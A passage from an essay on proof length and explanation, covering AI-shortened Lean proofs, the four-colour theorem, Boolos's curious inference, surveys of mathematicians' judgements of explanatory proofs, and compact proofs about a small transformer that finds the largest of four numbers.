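and asks for a proof that abc = −56. The original Lean proof has 214 tokens. It derives b = a + 6 and c = a + 11, finds that a = −4, b = 2 and c = 7, and multiplies. Gu and colleagues' system reduced it to 11 tokens, which state that a = −4 and leave the rest to automatic tactics. The original was certainly long-winded, but a student could learn from it how to solve the equations. The short version never mentions the values of b and c.

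In another example, shortening the proof arguably makes its plan easier to see. A proof that a certain sequence has the formula n! + 2ⁿ went from 320 tokens to 34. The shorter version gives only the outline of an induction, with three base cases and an inductive step, and leaves the algebra to automatic tactics.

### Short text, long check

A single tactic can set off a large calculation, so a proof that is short to read may take long to check. In one miniF2F problem, each term of a sequence is 1 more than the term before. The first 98 terms add up to 137, and the task is to prove that the even-numbered ones add up to 93. The original proof shows that the nth term is the starting value plus n, and uses this to work out both sums. Lean checks it in 0.9 seconds. The shortened proof has two tactics. One writes out both sums term by term, and the other solves the resulting equations. Lean takes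 10.8 seconds to check this version.

A person can write a better proof than either. Every even-numbered term is 1 more than the odd-numbered term before it, and there are 49 such pairs. If the even-numbered terms add up to E, the odd-numbered ones add up to E − 49, so 2E − 49 = 137 and E = 93. This argument is short because it uses the structure of the sequence, as the pairing proof does for the sum of the first n numbers. The two-command proof still depends on the long calculation, but its tactics carry out the steps without displaying them.

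The worst slowdown that Gu and colleagues describe comes from a proof that two whole numbers with greatest common divisor 8 and least common multiple 112 add up to at least 72. The original proof goes through the values of one number from 1 to 71 and eliminates 69 of them with a quick test before considering the other number. The shortened proof omits the test and goes through every pair of values up to 71, more than 5,000 in all, so verifying the proof takes 74.6 seconds instead of 4.9.

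These are exceptions in Gu and colleagues' results, where two thirds of the shortened PutnamBench proofs were more than 10 per cent faster to check than the originals. Lu and colleagues found only a weak relation between length and checking time. When they aimed only for short text, the ratio of new to original checking time averaged two for the miniF2F proofs. A few proofs whose times rose enormously account for that figure, since the average time in seconds fell.

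### Length as a target

People often shorten a proof by finding a structure that several cases share, but a program rewarded for short proofs has easier options, such as deleting results that only a reader needed or handing the problem to an automatic tactic. Lean guarantees that the shortened proof is still correct, but Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof* that formal correctness alone does not give a proof its value for mathematicians. They recall Yehuda Rav's thought experiment about an oracle that could say whether any mathematical statement is true. No proof could be shorter than the oracle's answer, but Rav thought the oracle would be a disaster for mathematics, because mathematicians invent methods and concepts while searching for proofs.

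The developers of these programs have little evidence about whether people find the shortened proofs easier to read. Gu and colleagues hope for proofs that are concise and readable, but their experiments measure length, checking time and usefulness as training data. Lu and colleagues argue that their rewrites are easier to read because many of them depend on fewer other results, which is indirect evidence at best. *LeanPolish* does not claim that its output is more readable. Another system, *ImProver 2* (2026), counts tactics, and its developers describe their measures as "proxies rather than reviewer-validated measures" of quality.

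One reply is that these programs should define length as the work of checking a proof, so that a short command that starts a long calculation would count as long. Gu and colleagues tried this by minimising heartbeats, Lean's count of the work it does. The short but slow miniF2F proofs disappeared, and the average length rose only from 75 tokens to 96. Lu and colleagues had a similar result when they favoured strategies that had reduced checking time before. The miniF2F proofs then became 30 per cent faster to check on average, instead of twice as slow. Gross and colleagues also count the work of checking when they measure proofs about neural networks, so their measure would include a long calculation started by a short command.

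But the reply covers only part of the problem. Stating that b = 2 and c = 7 gives Lean more to check, so a program that minimises checking would keep those values only if they made later steps quicker to check. A proof can also be short and quick to check but uninformative. Gu and colleagues' system replaced a search through 448 negative numbers with a single call to a standard procedure for whole-number arithmetic, cutting the checking time from 2.5 seconds to 0.5, but neither version shows why the result holds.

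Another option is to directly protect what readers need. In *Optimising Metamath Proofs for Human Working Memory*, Lindsay, Kaliszyk and Rizkallah (2026) optimise proofs in another formal system, Metamath, for the reader's memory. Bourigault still optimises for length but adds a filter. With few exceptions, it stops the program from replacing a step in which the author named a lemma, supplied a particular expression or set out the cases. It also forbids replacing a specialised tactic with a more general one, even if the result would be shorter. Language models that Bourigault trained on the filtered edits still produced some shorter proofs that broke these rules.

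## Very long proofs: the four-colour theorem and Boolos's inference

For some theorems, nobody has found a short proof. The best-known example is the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. In 1852, while colouring a map of English counties, Francis Guthrie wondered whether four colours were always enough. A proof came only in 1976, and it relied on a computer to check more than a thousand cases.

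### The two halves of the proof

A map can be turned into a network by putting a dot, or vertex, in each country and joining two vertices if their countries share a border. Extra lines only make colouring harder, so the proof only needs to consider networks whose lines divide the plane into triangles. If the theorem were false, there would be a smallest such network that needs a fifth colour. The proof lists small arrangements of vertices, called configurations, and shows that the list is unavoidable, meaning that this smallest network must contain at least one of them. It then shows that every configuration on the list is reducible, meaning that the smallest network can't contain it. This is a contradiction, so no such network exists.

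Alfred Kempe followed this plan in 1879 with configurations of a single vertex. Suppose a vertex has four neighbours, to its north, east, south and west. With the vertex removed, four colours are enough for the rest. If the neighbours use only three colours, the fourth is free for the missing vertex. Otherwise, suppose they are red, blue, green and yellow in that order. Consider every path from the northern neighbour that uses only red and green vertices. If none reaches the southern neighbour, swapping red and green along all of them turns the northern neighbour green and frees red. If one does, it cuts off the eastern neighbour from the western one, so swapping blue and yellow in the same way, starting from the east, frees blue.

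For a vertex with five neighbours, Kempe needed two swaps, and in 1890 Percy Heawood found that they can interfere with each other. Some networks have no vertex with fewer than five neighbours, so a correct proof needs larger configurations. For each configuration, someone has to check every colouring of the ring of vertices around it and show that swaps can turn that colouring into one that extends to the vertices inside. The number of colourings multiplies as the ring grows, which is why the proof needs a computer.

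The proof of unavoidability uses a method called discharging. Each vertex starts with a charge of 6 minus its number of neighbours. By Leonhard Euler's formula for planar networks, the charges always add up to 12, and moving charge between vertices doesn't change the total. So if moving charge around a network without certain configurations would leave no vertex with a positive charge, the total couldn't be 12, and that network can't exist.

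In a simple case, the method shows that if every vertex has at least five neighbours, some vertex with exactly five is next to one with five or six. Suppose no such pair exists. Each vertex with five neighbours has a charge of 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbour, which leaves 0. Vertices with six neighbours have no charge and receive none. A vertex with seven neighbours starts at −1. Since vertices with five neighbours are never adjacent, at most three of its neighbours can give it charge, so it stays below 0. Vertices with more neighbours end up lower still. The total is then at most 0, which contradicts the required total of 12.

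### From 1,482 configurations to 633, and up to 8,200

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, who proved the theorem in 1976, reduced the list to 1,936 configurations and then to 1,482, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). They needed 487 rules for moving charge. Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas cut the number of configurations to 633 in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997). Georges Gonthier later used a proof assistant to check a complete proof, which removed most remaining doubt that the theorem is true but was not meant to explain why.

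Cutting the list by more than half made the proof easier to check and to trust. Robertson and his co-authors announced it in *A new proof of the four-colour theorem* (1996), calling it simpler than Appel and Haken's "in several respects". They also confirmed a conjecture by Heinrich Heesch, the inventor of discharging, that a proof of unavoidability need not look beyond a vertex's neighbours and their neighbours. This is a real insight into planar networks, but it isn't about the number of configurations to check. They did not claim that a proof with 633 configurations explains the theorem better than one with 1,482.

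The number of configurations has since gone up. Steinberger's *An Unavoidable Set of D-Reducible Configurations* (2009) uses 2,822, because it allows only the most basic kind of reducibility. It describes the proof as technically simpler than both earlier ones, although it takes more computer time. A proof that allows fewer kinds of methods can therefore need more cases.

The most recent proof, *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026), uses more than 8,200 reducible configurations. Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues wanted a faster way to colour a network. The older proofs guarantee one place where the network can be reduced, so a program has to find it, reduce the network and start again. Colouring a network of n vertices this way takes about n² steps. Inoue and colleagues prove that there are many such places, in proportion to the size of the network,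 and that they are far enough apart to reduce together. Colouring then takes about n log n steps.

To find so many places, they had to search the flat parts of the network, where every vertex has six neighbours and the charge is zero. Earlier proofs had mainly used parts with positive charge. Large flat parts also occur in networks on other surfaces, such as a doughnut, so the result may help with colouring problems there. Quanta Magazine considers this new knowledge of structure more valuable than the main result. The proof with the most cases therefore added the most insight. But it also proves a stronger theorem, so its greater length is unsurprising.

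Carsten Thomassen, who co-authored the proof, still hopes for "a proof without the use of a computer". Carl Feghali claimed to have one in *A shorter proof of the Four Colour Theorem* (2024), a 13-page pen-and-paper argument that he calls his last attempt. But Inoue and colleagues stated in 2026 that all correct proofs use computers.

### Do the cases explain anything?

A brute-force proof explains little on Lange's account, because it treats the cases separately and doesn't trace their common result to a shared feature of the set-up.

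Dowek (2023), in *Explanation*, makes a similar complaint about the 1,482 configurations. Someone who drew 1,482 triangles and found that the perpendicular bisectors of the sides met at one point in each would not feel that the drawings had explained why.

Dowek proposes that an explanation proves a general statement without listing cases, and then applies it to the case in question. For example, multiplying out 12,345,679 × 36 proves that the answer is 444,444,444, but the row of fours remains a mystery. It is better to notice that 12,345,679 × 9 = 111,111,111 and multiply both sides by 4. The same argument works for every digit, so 12,345,679 × 63 is a row of sevens. (Why multiplying by 9 gives a row of ones then needs its own explanation, which Dowek finds in the remainders of a long division.)

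Dowek accepts some proofs by cases as explanatory. One, with two cases, shows that no whole number has the square 1,800, because 42² is too small, 43² is too large, and larger numbers have larger squares. Testing the numbers from 0 to 42 one by one would spoil the explanation. He suggests that a proof with 12 cases explains less than one with two and more than one with 1,482, though he doubts that anyone could say exactly where explanation stops. If he is right, reducing the number of cases for the four-colour theorem from 1,482 to 633 helped explanation, but far too little to matter.

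One can reply that the list of cases is only part of the proof. Discharging applies to every planar network at once, so that part meets Dowek's own standard. The small example above shows why vertices with few neighbours can't all be isolated from one another. Inoue and colleagues say that their proof is meant to explain why planar networks have so many reducible places, and that people should be able to read and understand everything except the running of the programs. They use a computer where the code for a case analysis is easier to understand than the same analysis done by hand.

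Each side seems to be right about a different half of the proof. The proof has to show that some configuration on the list must occur and that every configuration on the list is reducible. Discharging gives a general reason for the first, but nobody has a comparable reason for the second.

### Boolos's inference

It is possible that the four-colour theorem has a short proof that nobody has found. For an example that the logician George Boolos published in 1987, in "A Curious Inference", a short proof exists in one system of logic and can't exist in another. It has five premises:

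f(n, 1) = s(1)

f(1, s(x)) = s(s(f(1, x)))

f(s(n), s(x)) = f(n, f(s(n), x))

D(1)

if D(x), then D(s(x))

The conclusion is D(f(5, 5)), where 5 is short for s(s(s(s(1)))).

One can read s as "add one" and D as any property that 1 has and that passes from each number to the next. The first three premises define a function that grows extremely fast. Under this reading, f(1, x) is 2x, f(2, x) is 2ˣ, and f(3, x) is a stack of x twos, each the exponent of the one below. So f(3, 4) is 65,536, while f(3, 5) has nearly 20,000 digits. The value of f(4, 4) is a stack of 65,536 twos, and f(5, 5) is far larger.

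The conclusion is easy to believe. If 1 has the property, and whenever a number has it the next one does too, then every whole number has it, including f(5, 5). But first-order logic, the standard system, can't express this argument, because its statements can be about all objects but not about all properties or sets of objects. The obvious first-order proof works out f(5, 5) as a string of s's and applies the last premise once for each s. Boolos proved that every derivation in a standard textbook system has at least f(4, 4) symbols (Ketland, 2025, *Boolos's Curious Inference in Isabelle/HOL*), which is more than any creature or device could ever write down.

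### The one-page proof

Second-order logic also allows statements about sets, and there Boolos found a proof that takes about a page. Ketland divides it into fourteen lemmas, which depend on one new concept. A set is inductive if it contains 1 and, whenever it contains x, also contains s(x). N is the set of all things that belong to every inductive set, and it is the smallest inductive set.

The last two premises imply that the things with property D form an inductive set, so everything in N has D. Since 5 is in N, it remains to show that f(n, x) is in N whenever n and x are.

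The first case is n = 1. Here f(1, 1) is s(1), which is in N. If f(1, x) is in N, so is f(1, s(x)), because it equals s(s(f(1, x))). The values of x for which f(1, x) is in N therefore form an inductive set, so they include all of N.

Suppose that the claim holds for some n and every x in N. Then f(s(n), 1) is again s(1), which is in N. If f(s(n), x) is in N, then f(n, f(s(n), x)) is in N by assumption, and by the third premise this equals f(s(n), s(x)). So the claim holds for s(n) too, and hence for every n in N. Therefore f(5, 5) is in N and has the property D.

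The proof shows that applying f to members of N always gives a member of N, so the size of f(5, 5) doesn't matter and the proof never works it out. It would be hardly any longer for f(500, 500). Boolos also concluded that people recognise the inference as valid so easily that standard first-order logic can't be a good model of how they do it.

### Asking computers for the short proof

*A Lost Proof*, by Christoph Benzmüller and Manfred Kerber (2001), uses Boolos's problem as an example of why automated provers, programs that search for proofs, shouldn't always stay within first-order logic. Proof assistants have since checked versions of Boolos's proof that people entered in detail, but it is harder for a program to find the proof.

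Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and colleagues (2022), in *Who Finds the Short Proof?*, gave the problem to provers for higher-order logic, which includes second-order logic. None could solve it without help. The researchers then added two definitions, one of an inductive set and one of the relation that holds between x and y when f(x, y) is in the smallest inductive set. They supplied none of the lemmas. With these definitions, a prover called E found a proof in 13.8 seconds, and two others took 86 and 231 seconds. When the researchers combined the definitions into one, E found a proof in 0.3 seconds, but the other provers failed.

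The three proofs with two definitions had 45, 29 and 445 steps. The researchers warn against comparing these numbers, because what counts as a step differs between provers.

They hoped in 2022 that provers would soon invent such definitions themselves, and proposed that when a problem defines a function step by step, as this one does, the prover should introduce the corresponding inductive sets. But *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (Benzmüller, Fuenmayor and Pasetto, 2026) still describes provers' ability to do this as far too weak in general, so a person has to supply the definition.

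### Lemmas, definitions and stronger systems

Provers handle such definitions poorly because of how most of them treat lemmas. Suppose we want to prove D(1,025) from Boolos's last two premises. Going one number at a time takes 1,024 steps. We can get there faster by first proving that D passes from x to x + 2, which uses the last premise twice. Using that lemma twice proves that D passes from x to x + 4, and so on. The tenth lemma proves that D passes from x to x + 1,024, and one more step proves D(1,025). Each lemma takes two steps, so the whole proof takes 21. Each further lemma doubles the distance.

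Logicians call the use of a lemma a cut. Cut elimination can rewrite any proof in first-order logic without cuts. Here it would replace each use of a lemma with the lemma's proof, which would bring back all 1,024 steps. Provers usually search for cut-free proofs because there are fewer possibilities to try, but this excludes some short proofs. Dowek's explanations are also cuts, since they prove a general statement and then apply it. Eliminating the cut removes the generality and therefore, in his view, the explanation.

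However, ordinary lemmas can't make a first-order proof of Boolos's inference short enough to write out, because his lower bound holds even for proofs that use them. The lemmas that would help are about every inductive set, and first-order logic can't express them.

Even simple claims can become very long without definitions. In logic without numbers, "there are at least three books" has to be written as "for any two things, there is a book different from both", and larger numbers need more variables. Ketland (2005), in *Some more curious inferences*, estimates that saying a library has at least a million books would take about ten million symbols, or ten kilometres of print. He then considers 100 people who each live in one of 99 houses, so that two of them must share a house. Proving this takes a few lines with numbers, sets and functions, but would probably take more than a hundred million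 symbols without them.

Boolos's example is an instance of a general result Kurt Gödel announced in 1936. He compared a series of systems of arithmetic, in which the first covers only numbers, the second adds sets of numbers, the third adds sets of those sets, and so on. Moving up one level shortens some proofs by more than any given computable function. With 2ˣ, for example, there are infinitely many theorems whose shortest proof in the higher system has some length l, while every proof in the lower system is longer than 2ˡ.

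A statement about its own proofs gives an idea of why there is no limit to how much a stronger system can shorten a proof. Let S be the statement "S has no proof in system Z with fewer than a million symbols". If S had such a proof, Z would have proved a false statement. So if Z proves only truths, S is true and has no short proof in Z. It does have a long one, which consists of checking every string of fewer than a million symbols and confirming that none of them proves S. In a stronger system that can prove that Z is reliable, the few lines above are enough to prove S. The same argument works with a billion in place of a million, or with f(5, 5).

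### Arbitrary lengths or new ideas

One could conclude that proof length is arbitrary. The same inference can take one page to prove or more symbols than there are atoms in the universe, depending on the rules of the proof system. It would be strange if our understanding of the inference also depended on those rules.

The other reading is that the shorter proof contains something the longer one lacks. The concept of an inductive set captures the reason people give when they see that the conclusion must be true, so it is not an arbitrary abbreviation. The experiments with provers support this reading, since the prover E found the rest of the proof in less than a second once it had the right definition.

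But not every large saving comes from an idea like this. The ten lemmas about D cut the proof from 1,024 steps to 21, but they teach a reader little beyond a faster way of counting. Length alone can at most suggest that a proof contains such an idea, and one has to read the proofs to tell the two kinds of saving apart.

Gross told Filan that, for proofs about neural networks, one should either keep to a first-order system or measure checking time instead of length. The first-order proof of Boolos's inference is impossibly long, but a computer can check the second-order proof quickly. Checking time gives the more sensible answer here, because it allows the proof to use the concept that makes the conclusion obvious.

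The choice of logic matters less for networks, because Gross and colleagues don't count the general argument behind the calculation as part of the proof's length. That argument can use any concept, including a second-order one, without making the proof longer. The concept shortens the proof by reducing the calculation, and clever bookkeeping that reduces the calculation by the same amount shortens the proof just as much.

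## How mathematicians rate proofs when asked which explains more

Philosophers who write about explanatory proofs usually present an example, say whether it explains, and expect their readers to agree. In *Diversity in Proof Appraisal* (2014), Inglis and Aberdein object that no study they knew of had checked whether mathematicians do agree. In arguing against Steiner, Hafner and Mancosu at least cited a mathematician's opinion of his own proof, but one mathematician may be an outlier.

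### Nine proofs about one equation

A direct test came in 2021, when Mejía Ramos, Evans and colleagues, in *Mathematicians’ assessments of the explanatory value of proofs*, asked 38 mathematicians to compare nine proofs of a small theorem:

if x³ − 6x² + 11x − 6 = 2x − 2, then x = 1 or x = 4

Moving everything to the left gives x³ − 6x² + 9x − 4 = 0. The left side factorises as (x − 1)²(x − 4), which is zero only when x is 1 or 4. All nine proofs come from Philip Ording's book *99 Variations on a Proof*.

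The mathematicians, 16 from the University of Auckland and 22 from Rutgers University, each saw twenty random pairs of proofs. For each pair, they chose the proof that better explained why the theorem holds, without giving either a mark. This method, called comparative judgement, relies on the finding that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they measure one on its own.

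A statistical model turned the 760 choices into a score for each proof. If two proofs have scores s and t, the model predicts that a judge will prefer the first with probability

eˢ / (eˢ + eᵗ)

Two proofs with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen as the one that explains more. If one proof scores 1 higher than the other, it has about a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. Only the differences between scores are meaningful.

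| Proof | How it works | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary | Rearranges the equation and factorises it in stages, in prose | 1.52 |
| One-line | States the factorisation | 1.23 |
| Substitution | Replaces x with y + 1 and shows that y is 0 or 3 | 1.01 |
| Contradiction | Checks 1 and 4, then shows that a third solution would make 1 equal to 0 | 0.78 |
| Contrapositive | Shows that the two sides differ if x is neither 1 nor 4 | 0.56 |
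| Two-column | Gives the elementary argument in much more detail | −0.18 |
| Taylor series | Expands the left side as a Taylor series | −0.25 |
| Visual | Reshapes a cube of side x into a block with sides x − 1, x − 1 and x − 4 | −1.97 |
| Experimental | Uses a computer to find solutions very close to 1 and 4 | −2.70 |

To measure agreement among the judges, Mejía Ramos and colleagues repeatedly split them at random into two groups, scored the proofs separately for each group, and correlated the results. The average correlation was 0.947, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Pure and applied mathematicians also produced nearly the same scores.

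The study doesn't compare the scores with the lengths of the proofs, but a rough comparison shows that the ranking doesn't follow length. The one-line proof is the shortest but came second. The elementary proof came first, although it is longer because it works out the factors instead of just stating them. But their scores are close. By the model's formula, a judge would prefer the elementary proof to the one-line proof only about 57 per cent of the time.

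Length seems to matter more when two proofs use the same argument. The two-column proof is a longer version of the elementary one, and a judge would prefer the elementary version about 85 per cent of the time. The substitution and the Taylor series may be a similar case. Substituting y + 1 for x turns the equation into y³ − 3y² = 0. A Taylor series around 1 gives the same expression, with x − 1 in place of y, but requires several derivatives. The judges may have disliked the extra work or thought calculus out of place in a problem about factorising.

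The visual and experimental proofs may have come last because it is debatable whether they are proofs at all. They are also hard to rank by length. Philosophers often give pictures as examples of explanatory proofs and proofs by contradiction as examples of unexplanatory ones. Here the proof by contradiction did much better than the picture, but one proof of each kind can't show much about either kind in general. Nine proofs of one school-level equation also can't show whether shorter proofs generally explain more.

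It is also unclear whether the judges were agreeing about explanation. Lange claims that if nothing about a theorem is striking, it makes no sense to ask for an explanation beyond a proof. This equation arguably has nothing striking about it, yet the judges readily agreed on which proofs explain it best. Lange could reply that they were choosing the clearest proofs.

### Where "simple" and "explanatory" fall

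An older survey, reported in *Beauty Is Not Simplicity* (2014), covers many more proofs. Inglis and Aberdein asked 255 mathematicians, more than half of them doctoral students, to think of a proof they had recently read or refereed and to rate, on a five-point scale, how accurately each of 80 adjectives described it.

Inglis and Aberdein analysed the ratings with factor analysis, which psychologists also use to group words for personality traits. The method groups adjectives whose ratings rise and fall together and attributes each group to an underlying factor. They extracted five factors, which accounted for 45 per cent of the variation. One consisted of words such as "careless" and "flimsy" that hardly anyone had applied to the chosen proof, so they set it aside. They named the others aesthetics, intricacy, utility and precision.

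A loading, normally between −1 and 1, measures how closely an adjective goes with a factor. "Simple" had a loading of −0.58 on intricacy and much weaker loadings on the other factors. "Explanatory" was spread more evenly across the factors, with loadings of 0.37 on precision, 0.31 on utility, −0.31 on intricacy and only 0.10 on aesthetics. So mathematicians were somewhat more likely to call a proof explanatory if they also found it precise, useful and not too intricate.

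This makes simplicity only a weak sign of explanation. Inglis and Aberdein don't report the correlation between "simple" and "explanatory", but multiplying the two words' loadings on each factor and adding the products gives an estimate of about 0.2. "Short" was not among the 80 adjectives. The closest is probably "minimal", and its correlation with "explanatory", estimated the same way, is about 0.1. If these estimates are roughly right, one can infer little about whether a mathematician finds a proof explanatory from whether they find it simple or minimal.

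The paper's title refers to the correlation between "beautiful" and "simple", which was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero, although many mathematicians have said that the two qualities go together. Inglis and Aberdein suggest that simple proofs are easier to remember, so people who try to think of a beautiful proof tend to recall a simple one. The rule of thumb that shorter proofs explain more could have arisen in the same way, because an explanatory proof of a few lines, like Gauss's pairing, is easier to recall than one that fills a chapter.

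### One proof, 112 opinions

Each mathematician in that survey rated a different proof, so the survey couldn't show whether they would agree about the same one. Inglis and Aberdein therefore gave 112 mathematicians a single proof of the Sylvester–Gallai theorem, which says that if finitely many points don't all lie on one line, some line passes through exactly two of them.

The proof starts with a line through two or more of the points and another of the points not on that line, chosen so that the distance between them is the smallest among all such pairs. Suppose this line contained three of the points. Drop a perpendicular to it from the chosen point. At least two of the three must lie on the same side of the foot of the perpendicular (one of them may be at the foot itself). Draw a line from the chosen point to whichever of these two is farther from the foot. The other one is closer to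 this new line than the chosen point was to the old one, which contradicts the choice of the closest pair.

This proof appears in *Proofs from the Book*, a collection of supposedly perfect proofs, whose compilers call it "simply the best". The mathematicians rated it on twenty adjectives, four for each factor, and disagreed widely. Sixty per cent scored it below the midpoint on aesthetics, and 32 per cent scored it above. One group of 51 rated it high on aesthetics, precision and utility, while another of 36 rated it low on everything. Neither field nor career stage predicted a mathematician's ratings.

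Inglis and Aberdein inferred that mathematicians probably disagree about explanation too, because ratings of "explanatory" are roughly a mixture of the factors they had measured. But "explanatory" wasn't one of the twenty adjectives, and its loadings in the earlier survey imply that the factors account for only about a third of the variation in how people use it. When Mejía Ramos and colleagues asked about explanation directly, they found strong agreement. They attribute the difference mainly to having judges compare two proofs instead of rating one on its own.

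However, this agreement could come from mathematicians' shared training or their influence on each other, rather than from anything in the proofs. In a later experiment, reported in *Are aesthetic judgements purely aesthetic?*, Inglis and Aberdein found that mathematicians tend to conform to others' judgements of a proof's aesthetic qualities.

### Does explanation belong to the proof or to the reader?

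Philosophers distinguish ontic from epistemic accounts of explanatory proof. On ontic accounts, such as Steiner's, a proof explains because of its own features, whether or not anyone understands it. On epistemic accounts, such as that of Inglis and Mejía-Ramos, a proof explains only if it gives understanding to a particular reader, so the same proof may explain a theorem to a professor but not to a student.

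A fixed number such as length can measure explanation only if an ontic account is right, meaning that how much a proof explains doesn't depend on the reader. If it does, the same proof can explain a great deal to some people and nothing to others, and length could at most predict how well a proof explains to readers with a certain background.

Mejía Ramos and colleagues tried to get ontic judgements by telling the mathematicians not to think about how an audience might receive the proofs. They included the elementary and two-column proofs to check whether this had worked. Both proofs give the same argument, so their scores should have been close if the judges had considered only that, but they were 1.70 apart. The researchers suspect that the extra detail in the two-column proof got in the way of readers who didn't need it. Educational psychologists have found that guidance suited to beginners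 can hinder experts, so students who are still learning to factorise might well prefer the two-column proof.

A defender of an ontic account would have to find some other difference between the two proofs that doesn't depend on readers. Length is an obvious candidate, but it would also favour the one-line proof, and the judges slightly preferred the elementary one.

The elementary and two-column versions may be two proofs, or one proof written out twice. In *On Proof*, a 2025 special issue of *Annals of Mathematics and Philosophy*, Roy Wagner discusses how the problem of deciding what counts as one proof affects the way people evaluate proofs. If the two versions are the same proof, that proof has no single length. Gross and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they measure the record of a particular program running on a particular model.

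Epistemic accounts predict that different readers will give different answers. The judges' strong agreement is only weak evidence against these accounts, because all the judges knew a great deal about polynomials and probably had similar students in mind, if they thought of an audience at all. An epistemic account predicts less agreement about harder proofs in specialised fields. Mejía Ramos and colleagues leave that prediction for others to test, and also propose using their method on the disputed case of proofs by induction.

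Even if explanation depends on the reader, it need not be a matter of taste. In *Scientific understanding across disciplines*, De Regt, Cornelissen and colleagues (2026) hold that whether a scientific theory is intelligible depends on the skills and background of the scientists who use it. But they also offer an objective test of whether those scientists can recognise characteristic consequences of the theory without exact calculation. One could test understanding of a proof similarly. Someone who has understood Gauss's pairing should be able to say what happens to the sum if the numbers go up in twos, and the proof's length does not measure that ability.

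Readers' feeling that they have understood a proof may influence their other judgements of it. In *Does understanding moderate aesthetic appraisals of proofs?*, Kinnear and Inglis (2025) had undergraduates rate the aesthetics of a proof and assessed their understanding of it in three ways. The students' own reports of how well they understood the proof were moderately associated with their aesthetic ratings. The experiment concerns beauty, not explanation, but it is a reason to be careful with ratings from people who may only think they have understood.

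### Simplicity and structural depth

Wilhelm, in *Comparing Mathematical Explanations*, takes the ontic side and gives length a limited role. He proposes that when two proofs derive the same theorem from the same premises, the more explanatory one better balances simplicity and structural depth. Simplicity depends on the number of lines in a fully formal version of the proof, the length of those lines and the number of non-logical symbols. Depth is the degree to which the facts in the proof illuminate the structures that the theorem and premises describe. Wilhelm doesn't define depth further, but he gives examples, such as a fact about how the primes are distributed being deeper than a fact about one prime. Deeper proofs are usually less simple, because deep facts make a proof longer.

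One of his examples, which he takes from Lange, concerns a calculator keypad:

7 8 9

4 5 6

1 2 3

Take any row, column or main diagonal, and write its three digits forwards and then backwards, as in 123,321 or 852,258. All sixteen numbers that one can make this way are divisible by 37. One proof divides each of them by 37. The other observes that the three digits are always evenly spaced, so they are a, a + d and a + 2d for some a and d. The number is then

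111,111a + 12,210d = 1,221 × (91a + 10d)

and 1,221 is 3 × 11 × 37. This proof also applies to evenly spaced digits that don't form a line on the keypad, such as 1, 3 and 5, and indeed 135,531 is 37 × 3,663.

Wilhelm's account gives the expected verdict, that the second proof explains more. But he regards the second proof as both simpler and deeper, so the example doesn't test how to balance the two qualities. For a harder test, we can restrict the theorem to the top row, which leaves only two numbers:

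789,987 = 37 × 21,351

987,789 = 37 × 26,697

These two lines are now a complete proof, shorter than the algebra. Most people would probably still say that the algebra explains more. Wilhelm can agree if the algebra's depth outweighs its length, but his account doesn't specify how much depth makes up for how many lines. The same problem arises with the two-squares theorem, where Zagier's proof is shorter but the proof with Gaussian integers is arguably deeper.

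Wilhelm also expects proofs by contradiction to explain less in general than direct proofs, partly because they tend to be slightly longer. He gives a direct proof that the square root of 2 is irrational in seven lines and a matching proof by contradiction in eight. The judges at Auckland and Rutgers preferred the proof by contradiction to two of the direct proofs, the two-column proof and the Taylor series proof. Wilhelm allows for exceptions, so this doesn't refute him, but without a measure of depth it is hard to say which exceptions his account predicts.

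Gross and colleagues weigh a proof's length against its tightness, which is easier to measure than depth but cannot replace it. The two proofs in the keypad example establish the same theorem, so a measure of how much each proves could not tell them apart.

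## A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers: proofs from long to short

Gross and colleagues wanted to know whether it is possible to reason formally about a trained model with less computation than running it on every input. They began the work on compact proofs about trained networks with a deliberately easy task, picking the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and presented the results at NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. Four numbers is the longest input for which they had enough computing power to run the brute-force proof, so they could compare every less computationally demanding proof with the model's exact accuracy.

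### The model

The network is a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. It has 8,320 weights and one layer with a single attention head, which carries information from one position in the input to another. Language models have billions of weights and dozens of layers, each with multiple attention heads.

Each number from 0 to 63 has a list of 32 weights, and so does each of the four positions. To represent a 40 in first place, the model adds the list for 40 to the list for the first position. The attention head then computes a score for each position from what is there and what is in the last position. It converts the four scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. A position with score a gets the share

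eᵃ / (sum of eᵃ over the four positions)

Each position also supplies points for and against each of the 64 possible answers. The head averages these points, weighting each position by its share of attention. The last number adds a few more points through a path that bypasses the head. The model's answer is the one with the most points.

In *Guarantees-Driven Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the project, Gross gives the example of the input 40, 62, 3, 0. The correct answer, 62, gets 32.6 points. Its neighbours 61 and 63 get 16.8 and 0.6, and 0, 1 and 2 all get negative totals.

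Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies of the network from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random inputs, less than 2.5 per cent of the 16.8 million possible. The average accuracy over all possible inputs was 0.9992, or roughly 13,000 mistakes per copy.

### Attend to the largest number and copy it

If we ignore position, the attention scores fit in a table with 64 rows, one for each possible last number, and 64 columns, one for each number the head can attend to. In the trained models, the rows are nearly identical and each rises steadily from left to right, although the 4,096 entries could have been unrelated. The score therefore depends on the number attended to and hardly at all on the last number.

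When a number goes up by 1, its score rises by about 1.24 on average, which multiplies its attention by e¹·²⁴, or about 3.4. In the input 62, 61, 61, 61, the 62 still gets about 53 per cent of the attention, although the other numbers are as close to it as they can be without being equal. In 40, 62, 3, 0, the 62 gets almost all of the attention.

Singular value decomposition gives a more exact test. It splits a table into a sum of simpler tables, in which each entry is a number for its row times a number for its column. Each simpler table has a singular value, which measures its size. For the attention table, the largest singular value is about 7,800 and the next is about 13, so one simpler table accounts for almost all of the attention table. Its row numbers are nearly all the same, and its column numbers rise with the number attended to.

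A second 64-by-64 table lists how many points each attended number adds to each answer. On average, a number adds about 22 points more to itself than to any other answer, so the head in effect copies whatever it attends to. Copying fails for numbers up to about 6. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in 7⁴ = 2,401 inputs, or one in 7,000.

The remaining parts do little. The direct path typically adds or subtracts about 2.5 points. When Gross and colleagues set the effect of position on the attention scores to zero, average accuracy rose from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

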